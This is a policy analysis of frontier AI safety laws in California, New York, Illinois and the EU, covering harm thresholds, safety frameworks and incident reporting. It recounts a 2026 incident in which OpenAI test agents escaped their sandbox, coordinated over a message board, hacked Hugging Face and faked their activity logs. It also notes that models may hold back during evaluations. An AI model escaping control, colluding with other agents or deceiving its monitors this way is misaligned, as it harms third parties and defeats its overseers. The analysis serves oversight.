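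This approach covers the human-directed cyberattack that California's definition seems to miss. But "significant impact" has no fixed threshold, so a company that is optimistic about its own model may decide that a $300 million attack wouldn't qualify. California's definition also requires judgement about which risks are foreseeable and material, but after an accident, a developer and a regulator could usually agree on whether more than 50 people had died or been seriously hurt.

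There is nothing natural about the number 50. Chin gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe.

### Capability thresholds, severity scales and expected loss

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the forerunner of SB 53, in 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A capability threshold would meet this objection by requiring precautions once a model can do something dangerous, whatever its size.

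SB 53 uses capability thresholds only for companies that already meet its compute and revenue tests. These large developers set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and they must describe how they define and assess them. Signatories to the EU's code also set their own criteria, based on capabilities they can measure.

Developers use evaluations to check whether a model has reached these thresholds, but evaluations are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model fails to break into a test server, the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. It may also have recognised the test and held back. Testing every small model would be impractical, so a law based on capabilities would probably still need something like a compute threshold to decide which models to test.

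A legislature can use a severity scale to attach different duties to different amounts of harm. Nuclear regulators rate events from 0 to 7, with each step roughly ten times as severe as the one before. An AI law could require a company to record a minor event, report a moderate one and suspend the model after a severe one. The company would have less to gain from disputing each threshold than it would under a law with only one, but there would be more thresholds to dispute.

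NIST's definition of risk combines likelihood and severity, which suggests multiplying the two to get an expected loss. A one-in-five annual chance of losing $10 million and a one-in-1,000 annual chance of losing $2 billion both have an expected loss of $2 million a year. A company could insure itself against the $10 million loss fairly easily, but the $2 billion loss might bankrupt it and leave victims without compensation, so a regulator has good reason to treat the two risks differently.

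The bigger problem is that nobody knows the probability of rare AI accidents. If experts put the chance of the $2 billion loss anywhere from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the expected loss would range from $20 million to $200,000. A developer could choose an estimate that kept the expected loss below the threshold.

### A worked example for AI-enabled cyberattacks

"Harm from AI-enabled cyberattack" is a typical category in a risk framework. A regulator could turn it into a test by using Chin's distinction between a hazard, the event it leads to and the consequence. Here the hazard is a model's ability to hack, the event is an attack and the consequence is the damage. A test that measured damage would come too late to prevent it, so the rule below is based on measuring the model's ability. The figures in the rule are illustrative.

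| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How many test networks the model can take over from start to finish without human help |
| Measurement | Outside testers build 20 private networks that resemble those of mid-sized companies. The model gets ten attempts at each, with up to $5,000 of computing per attempt, and one success is enough. |
| Threshold | Four of the 20 networks |
| Response | The developer tells the regulator within seven days, tightens security around the model and delays release until testers can no longer get it to carry out these attacks despite its safeguards. |

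The networks have to be private because a model may have seen the solutions to public tests during training. The testers would measure the model's capabilities using a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and then test the safeguards separately. Ten attempts are more realistic than one because attackers can try again. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, if the attempts are independent. The 200 attempts would cost at most $1 million in computing, which a large frontier developer could afford.

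Luck would still affect the result. If a model took over four of the 20 networks, its true success rate on similar networks could plausibly be between 6% and 44% (the 95% confidence interval). With 20 successes on 100 networks, the range would narrow to between 13% and 29%, but the test would cost five times as much. The regulator should also count the first complete run, because otherwise a developer could repeat the test until its model happened to take over only three networks.

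The threshold of four is a policy choice. Ideally, a regulator would base it on how much real-world damage a model with that score could do, but there is little evidence linking test scores to losses. Some current models would probably reach the threshold. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) note in *Trust but Verify* that models have already exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A ban on every model that reached the threshold might therefore be hard to sustain, so the response here relies on safeguards.

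### Ten invented incidents under three harm thresholds

A regulator also needs a threshold for harm that has already happened. In each of the ten invented incidents below, a frontier model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and all the damage counts as property damage. The last column is a judgement about whether a report would give officials something to act on, such as a new method of attack or a failure of the developer's controls.

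| Invented incident | Damage | Deaths or serious injuries | Useful to officials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalises an online shop through a known flaw | $200,000 | 0 | No |
| Escapes a test and copies a software company's data | $600,000 | 0 | Yes |
| Locks a clinic's records by a new method, delaying urgent care | $1.5 million | 1 | Yes |
| Disrupts warehouse machinery through a known flaw | $3 million | 1 | No |
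| Empties a credit union's accounts by a new method | $8 million | 0 | Yes |
| Shuts down a retail chain's tills through a known flaw | $15 million | 0 | No |
| Takes over a water plant's controls | $40 million | 3 | Yes |
| Wipes a hospital group's systems | $120 million | 12 | Yes |
| Corrupts a payment network's records | $700 million | 0 | Yes |
| Destroys a cloud provider's stored data | $2 billion | 0 | Yes |

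California's current threshold combines $1 billion with more than 50 people. The alternatives below each change one of those numbers and keep the other.

| Threshold | Incidents covered | Useful incidents missed | Needless reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than $1 billion, or more than 50 people | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| More than $10 million, or more than 50 people | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| More than $1 billion, or at least one death or serious injury | 5 | 3 | 1 |

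The current threshold catches only the attack on the cloud provider and misses one that killed or seriously injured 12 people at a hospital group. The two lower thresholds have identical totals but catch different incidents. The $10 million threshold catches the payment network incident but misses the clinic one, and the threshold of one serious injury does the reverse. A law that used both lower thresholds would cover seven incidents, including two that needn't be reported, and would still miss two that would be useful to report.

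A money threshold would miss the model that escaped its test, which did little damage but may be the most important warning on the list. A threshold low enough to include that incident would also include many ordinary attacks. It would be simpler to require a report whenever a model escapes its developer's control, whatever the damage.

The table understates the burden of low thresholds, because small incidents are far more common than large ones. If there were 100 attacks like the one on the retail chain, the $10 million threshold would produce 104 reports, of which 100 would be needless. That threshold might still be worthwhile, because a needless report could take a few days of work, whereas missing the hospital attack could leave other hospitals without a warning. But officials would need enough staff to find the four reports that mattered.

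### California's proposal to lower the threshold to one person

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1), which would rewrite much of SB 53. It would lower the casualty threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

The bill would also cover more models and change which companies count as large. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly endorses the bill, it would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI, as a catastrophic risk. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) defines large developers as those that spend more than $100 million a year on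 frontier AI research and development, which would include a rich laboratory with no sales.

Bauer-Kahan argues that models have advanced faster than legislators expected. Her office says it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met SB 53's reporting threshold, including the one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents therefore comes from companies that chose to disclose them. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors the bill, said SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". *Is one death from AI too many?* (La, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, also supports lowering the threshold.

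The Hugging Face breach is a good argument for the bill, but not for this part of it. Nobody is known to have died or suffered a serious injury, so lowering the threshold to one person would not alone have made the breach reportable. A separate provision in AB 1 would require companies to report loss-of-control incidents of this kind.

A better argument for the lower number is that if a model acting on its own kills one person, the same failure could kill many more the next time. Officials should hear about the first death instead of waiting for 51 victims.

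Opponents could reply that one serious injury is not a catastrophe, and that product liability law already deals with the foreseeable risk that a ladder or car will injure someone. If the bill kept SB 53's list of pathways, it would cover far fewer injuries than that comparison suggests, because the model would still have to do something like evade control or act in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Even so, developers and officials could spend time on small accidents that they should have spent on preventing large ones. The Reason Foundation, writing before AB 1, praised SB 53's "clear and narrow scope", although it criticised the fixed compute threshold.

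Breaking with other states could also leave developers with more than one definition to apply. New York's legislature originally set its threshold at 100 people, according to the industry group CCIA, but the state settled on California's 50. Illinois uses 50 too, so a developer can currently apply one definition in all three states. Anthropic's draft federal bill would also keep the higher numbers. The government could block a model only if it risked 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and only with a judge's approval, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Proposes AI Safety Bill With Strict Death Threshold* (2026).

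Much of the disagreement comes from using one definition for two purposes. In SB 53, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what a large developer's safety framework must address and helps determine which incidents the developer must report. A threshold of one person makes sense for reports, which take fairly little work. It makes less sense for planning, because a developer would have to work through a huge number of ways its model might injure somebody, or decide that hardly any of them were "material". California could keep the threshold at 50 people for safety frameworks and use one person for incident reports.

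## Requiring companies to publish safety frameworks and keep to them

California's SB 53 lets each large frontier developer set most of its safety rules in its own framework. New York and Illinois have copied this approach, and CSIS also finds it in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Its effect therefore depends heavily on what the companies choose to write.

### How SB 53 turns a company's document into a duty

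The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI policies, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The most important are the thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and the precautions the developer takes in response. Others include the use of outside evaluators, protection of unreleased models against theft, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards. These could include NIST's framework, but the law doesn't require the developer to adopt any particular standard.

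The developer must then "implement" and "comply with" its framework. Before 2026, a company that ignored its framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's attorney general can now seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It can change the framework at any time without approval, but it must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. This stops developers from keeping material changes secret, but a developer could still weaken a commitment shortly before releasing a model that would have broken it, and the law seems to let it wait up to a month to tell the public.

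When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. Smaller frontier developers need only give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, a website, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their safety framework. They can put this information in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model.

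The trigger for this report is weaker than it appears because a company can influence how often it has to report. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party for purposes other than developing or evaluating it, so a model that only its developer uses never needs a report. The developer's framework also describes how the company decides that a model has changed enough to count as substantially modified.

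The law relies on confidential summaries to oversee developers' internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from that use. A developer that has made no assessment seems to have nothing to send. Whether it must make one depends largely on its framework, which has to cover internal risks but need not commit the company to testing on any particular date.

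No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban covers statements outside the documents the law requires, so a developer could break it in a blog post or an interview with its chief executive. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt.

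The attorney general could check a specific fact, such as how long outside experts tested a model, much more easily than a vague assurance. The same is true of companies' claims about the White House Accord.

### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a substantial amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act omits the ban in the legislature's original bill on large developers releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the state also replaced its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test.

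One difference in wording could still matter. California requires a framework that "describes how" the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A company could describe its approach to thresholds by writing that it consults experts and considers the evidence, but that statement would less easily qualify as a detailed account of how it handles thresholds.

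New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services a general power to write rules, including further publication requirements. The office could use that power to explain what "in detail" means. SB 53 grants no comparable power, so California would probably need another statute to impose a binding standard of detail. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still faces in implementing the law.

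Illinois kept California's softer wording. Its main addition to the published documents is that large developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* says this is meant to help people verify claims about models. The format would also make many reports easier to compare at once, although the act doesn't require companies to use the same tests or units. Illinois also requires an annual outside audit of compliance.

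The framework duty in Illinois starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that California, New York and Illinois have created a national standard in practice, because developers will offer the same models everywhere. A company could satisfy all three laws with one framework, and readers in California would then also get the detail that New York requires.

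### The EU's framework and model report

Companies that sign the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice report mainly to the regulator. They give the AI Office their framework and, before putting each model on the market, a model report. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. It must also justify the company's conclusion that the remaining risk is acceptable, which SB 53 does not require of its summaries.

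The public gets much less, because signatories publish summaries of these documents only if and to the extent necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also gives the AI Office a standard for judging frameworks. Signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If four companies test for a dangerous capability with tools and expert help, and a fifth only asks the model a few questions, the AI Office can object even if the fifth company followed its framework exactly. California's attorney general would have trouble finding a violation in the same case.

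The Commission can enforce the underlying legal duties by requesting information, demanding access to models or ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public and "in detail" | Public, from 2028 | Full version to the AI Office |
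| Document at release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Public transparency report with machine-readable risk summaries | Model report to the AI Office |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summaries on a schedule the developer can set | Confidential summaries, with the state agreeing to any change from every three months | Confidential summaries, with the state agreeing to any change from every three months | No separate summary |
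| Yardstick beyond the company's own text | None | None | None | Often the state of the art |

### Redactions and the choice of audience

All three states let a developer black out parts of its published documents only when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the content itself, and keep the full text for five years.

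The developer decides which redactions are necessary. Since SB 53 doesn't require it to send the state an unredacted version, officials may have to open an investigation to find out whether the redacted text is dangerous, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, or merely embarrassing, such as a poor test score. Illinois lets the outside auditor see the full text. New York's original bill would have gone further by giving officials access, on request, to a version with only the redactions required by federal law.

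A big advantage of publishing over confidential reporting is that people outside the government can also check companies' claims. Engineers at rival companies can spot an implausible result, and employees can see when a public claim doesn't match what happened. An agency with a handful of specialists might miss both. Confidential summaries of internal use don't get that scrutiny, because California exempts them from public-records requests and limits access to officials with a specific need to see them.

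Companies can be more candid with a regulator than with the public. A developer that has found a way around its own safeguards should tell the government, but publishing the method before fixing the problem would be reckless. Forcing companies to publish also raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where the First Amendment restricts compelled speech.

A law could require companies to publish their thresholds, scores and release decisions, but give test materials and details of any unfixed weaknesses only to the regulator. An attacker would learn very little from reading that a model took over three of 20 test networks, but a list of the flaws it exploited would be valuable. SB 53 allows this division but mostly lets the developer decide what goes where.

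### Why vague promises are safer for the company

Suppose two developers take the same precautions, but one's framework says it will delay release if a model gains control of four of 20 test networks, while the other's says it will apply "appropriate mitigations". If both release a model that gained control of five, the first has broken California's law and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives the first company a reason to make its framework vaguer.

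Companies also have reasons to make their frameworks specific, though these reasons don't in themselves give the attorney general a commitment to enforce. The law requires frameworks to cover thresholds, so one that omitted them would not comply. Large customers may want specifics before they buy, and a company that wants stricter rules for its rivals may want to show that it can follow them itself.

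The companies' frameworks were already vague before the law applied. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Frameworks scored from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, on each criterion, and firm wording scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency.

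Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere was last with 8%. A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best answers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

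The last column is more useful than the ranking. Governance includes risk committees and internal audits, which banks have had for decades. At least one AI company had made a fairly strong commitment on most of these measures, so the others can't easily argue that doing so is impossible. On risk analysis, even the combined best answers scored only 39%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could check. Legislators could probably require better governance now, but precise risk limits would have to wait for better science.

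The scores have some serious limitations. The researchers judged documents, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly, while a careless one with a good writer would score well. They also checked whether each commitment existed, but not whether it was any good. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Aviation is a demanding benchmark for a field this young, so a score of 34% shouldn't be read as falling short of a standard that others have met. The examples of wording are more convincing than the percentages because readers can check them.

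xAI's draft framework of February 2025 committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies. In the August version, xAI wrote that it "may notify" them. The draft also contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version dropped. Between the two, xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold for AI that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The company's September 2025 version compares progress with unspecified "historical rates".

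Both companies published their new versions before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, so the law did not cause these changes. It would now require a company to justify a material change of this kind. Anthropic gave a long justification in February 2026 when it removed a commitment to pause development unilaterally. That let outsiders argue with its reasons but did not preserve the commitment.

A developer can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legally binding document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 and similar laws, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because they considered it more comprehensive. The ban on misleading statements may still cover what Anthropic says about the voluntary policy, but the duty to comply applies to the framework it publishes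 under the law.

### Rewriting one vague commitment

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework says that a model's safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system poses an acceptable risk. Under this wording, the company could learn that users had found a reliable way around its safeguards and still follow its framework without updating the safety case. An enforceable version might read as follows, with illustrative figures.

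> Each month, an outside team will try 200 times to get the released model to give weapons help that company policy forbids. If more than four attempts succeed, the company will repeat the tests behind the model's safety case within ten days. If the model no longer passes, the company will restrict the affected uses within 24 hours and publish a revised safety case within 30 days. The company will keep dated records of every test and decision for five years.

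If the outside team records nine successes on 3 March and the company has not repeated the tests by 13 March, the company is in breach, even if nobody was harmed and every executive sincerely thought a repeat was unnecessary. An investigator would need only the test log to establish this.

The limit of four allows for chance variation. Assuming the attempts are independent, the team would exceed four successes in about 5% of months if the safeguards fail on 1% of attempts, and in about 97% of months if they fail on 5%. A lower limit would catch smaller problems but cause more false alarms, which would take up staff time.

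This version still has loopholes. The company pays the outside team and could ask it to try only weak tricks. It could also raise the limit from four to 40 and publish a paragraph explaining why. But anyone could compare the two numbers, whereas "if deemed necessary" gives them no number to compare. A company that wants some discretion could add a right to skip the repeat tests, provided it publishes its reasons within the same ten days.

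### When disclosure has changed behaviour

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so the best evidence on whether publication makes companies safer comes from other laws.

The most encouraging case is mining. After an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 people in 2010, Congress required companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records online. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines owned by SEC-registered companies with other mines, before and after the change. At the mines covered by the rule, safety citations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% relative to the others.

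The result is surprising because the information was not new. Stock-market reactions and the holdings of investment funds suggested that investors had started to notice it. The companies covered by the law weren't chosen at random, and owners of listed mines may have reacted differently to the disaster for reasons other than the law. The comparison with other mines still rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that mining was becoming safer everywhere. Labour productivity also fell at the covered mines, so the improvement seems to have cost the companies something.

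Similarly, listed companies in the United Kingdom that had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports cut those emissions by about 8% relative to European peers, according to a 2021 study. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a model for AI.

New York City's Local Law 144 has done much worse. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants have had to commission a bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

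The study couldn't show how many of the employers with no report, more than 95% of the total, were breaking the law. The law applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law, and outsiders can't tell which. The city could have avoided much of this uncertainty by requiring employers that use any screening software to publish a short statement of whether the law applies and why.

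### What companies tell investors about AI

US securities law already requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies. The share that named AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers also read filings from 50 companies more closely and found that many of the warnings were generic or gave little detail about what the company was doing.

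Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these warnings with actual AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. The researchers used language models, whose labels agreed closely with a human coder's, to sort incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk. They then checked whether the company had disclosed the type of risk that matched the incident.

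In half of the cases (950), the company never disclosed the type of risk involved. In 845, it had disclosed that type of risk before the incident and still did so afterwards. The company disclosed the type of risk for the first time after the incident in only 99 cases. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

Companies' disclosures depended heavily on who bore the harm. Their filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving driver-assistance software, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to the company's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent, Alphabet, had warned investors about risks like the chatbot's message but not about risks like the news sites' loss of traffic.

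This doesn't mean Alphabet broke securities law, because a harm to Turkish newspapers may not matter much to someone deciding whether to buy its shares. Large companies disclosing more of everything doesn't by itself explain the gap. Prior warnings existed for 1% of the harms to society, compared with 29% when the researchers randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents.

The half that filings did cover probably overstates useful disclosure, because a general sentence about the right type of risk counted as a match. When a company had already disclosed the risk, it left the passage unchanged after 45% of incidents and made only unspecific edits after another 44%. The study also leaves out companies that didn't file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

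Coverage has improved, however. Companies failed to disclose the relevant type of risk in 68% of incidents in 2022 and in 26% in the first half of 2026. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement was due to new laws and how much to the attention that followed ChatGPT.

Voluntary disclosure leaves even more out. Saeri and colleagues checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest companies for the same 24 risks. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none of these risks. Of the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

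### Why some disclosure laws worked better

Mine owners had little control over what they disclosed. Government inspectors wrote the citations, and readers could compare companies' citation counts. The employers in New York City decided whether they had to publish at all. Companies that report to the SEC have to file, but they decide which AI risks matter to investors and how specifically to describe them.

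The audience also has to be able to act on the information. Mine owners cared what investors thought, but a job applicant who finds no audit on an employer's website can do little except apply elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues describe how the robotaxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after a 2023 accident, but they attribute changes like this to pressure from regulators, courts and the press. They also cite AI companies that narrowed their systems' error gaps after independent auditors measured the gaps and made them public.

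SB 53 avoids the worst problem with New York City's law because its compute and revenue thresholds leave a company much less room to decide that the law doesn't apply, and anyone can check online whether the company has published a framework. The framework's contents are more like those of a securities filing, since the company chooses both the test and the wording.

A legislature could make transparency reports more like mine records by requiring each one to include the same few items: each threshold, the model's score, the number of attempts, who ran the test, and whether the company released the model even though it exceeded the threshold. A company that ran no test would have to write "none". The tests would still differ between companies at first, but readers could easily compare which tests each company had not run.

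Even then, legislators shouldn't expect to measure success as easily as in mining. Mines injure enough people every year for researchers to detect a 13% fall in injuries. Catastrophes that kill more than 50 people are too rare for a drop in their number to show whether SB 53 works. Researchers would instead have to track measures such as how often safeguards fail in testing, which they can do only if companies publish the figures.

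## Requiring companies to report incidents

Incident reports can show officials where a safety framework failed because they describe what a developer's models did, whereas frameworks and transparency reports mostly describe what the developer expects the models to do. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all require incident reports, but probably none of their laws clearly covers the best-known AI incident of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked another company.

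### What counts as an incident

SB 53 requires frontier developers of any size to report a "critical safety incident", which in AGORA's copy of the law means any of four things:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
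3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require actual harm, and the second requires harm above the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. They therefore exclude near misses and much real damage. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless someone was hurt.

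### Deadlines, recipients and contents

A California developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. A company still deciding whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not yet discovered one. New York allows 72 hours and leaves much less room for that argument. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief test, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

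All three states set a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches probably have a shorter deadline than deaths because an attack may still be spreading, and officials can do something about it.

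| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code (signatories) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in July 2026 | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Awareness of the model's involvement |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
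| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | A state agency and the attorney general | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

The states require very little information. A California report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists the same four items for New York. A developer could fit them all in a paragraph. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

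Signatories to the EU code must describe the harm, the chain of events and their response in the first report. They then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report includes a root cause analysis and any patterns the company has found, which can include patterns in near misses.

California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so the public sees almost none of this information. From 1 January 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) must produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. The office can pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but SB 53 gives it no clear power to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. Its portal also accepts confidential reports from the public, according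 to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

### The Hugging Face breach

In early summer 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. It ran agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public on 9 July, and on a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their abilities accurately, it switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. It confined the agents to a test environment with no open internet access.

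The agents escaped anyway, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently because they reasoned that the test answers might be stored there. OpenAI had told the models to hack but not to leave the test or attack another company, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents also left messages for one another on a message board. About 1,200 found it and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

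Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI took some days to connect the attack to its own test, and announced the connection on 21 July. The public found out because Hugging Face was alert and OpenAI chose to disclose its role.

### Why California did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was plainly right about the first three parts of the definition. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the parts on model weights and loss of control, even though OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The second part doesn't apply because the damage came nowhere near $1 billion, although the agents did two of the things on SB 53's list of catastrophic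 pathways when they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control.

The fourth part is harder. Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) splits it into three elements and finds each uncertain.

The first element is deception against the developer. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, two research groups that had investigated under limits set by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That is hard to interpret as anything but deception aimed at monitoring.

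The second element excludes evaluations designed to elicit the behaviour. That exclusion probably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and, as far as anyone knows, not to elicit deception of OpenAI. KQED read the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of test.

The remaining requirement is that the incident demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because the damage was small and far short of mass casualties. But one could also reasonably argue that if hundreds of agents can escape, coordinate, attack a company and falsify their logs, similar agents might do far worse to a hospital network or a power company. The developer is the first to decide whether the incident meets this requirement, and SB 53 doesn't explain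 how to choose between these views.

Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August, but it looks weaker now that the investigators have published their findings about the logs, which they did more than two weeks later. It is also unclear whether the unreleased model was a "frontier model", because OpenAI has not said publicly whether it trained that model with more than 10^26 operations.

The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is fair as a general point, since the state's AI office would learn little from the theft of an OpenAI employee's laptop. But in this incident the company's own models carried out the attack, and the legislature included loss of control and deception in the definition, so it evidently wanted to hear about some failures of this kind.

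### The same facts under the other laws

The answer would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws, had they been in force, because both states copied California's definition. The only difference is that they would have required a qualifying incident to be reported sooner. OpenAI must have known of its models' role by 21 July. Counting from that date, any required report would have been due by 24 July in New York and Illinois and by 5 August in California.

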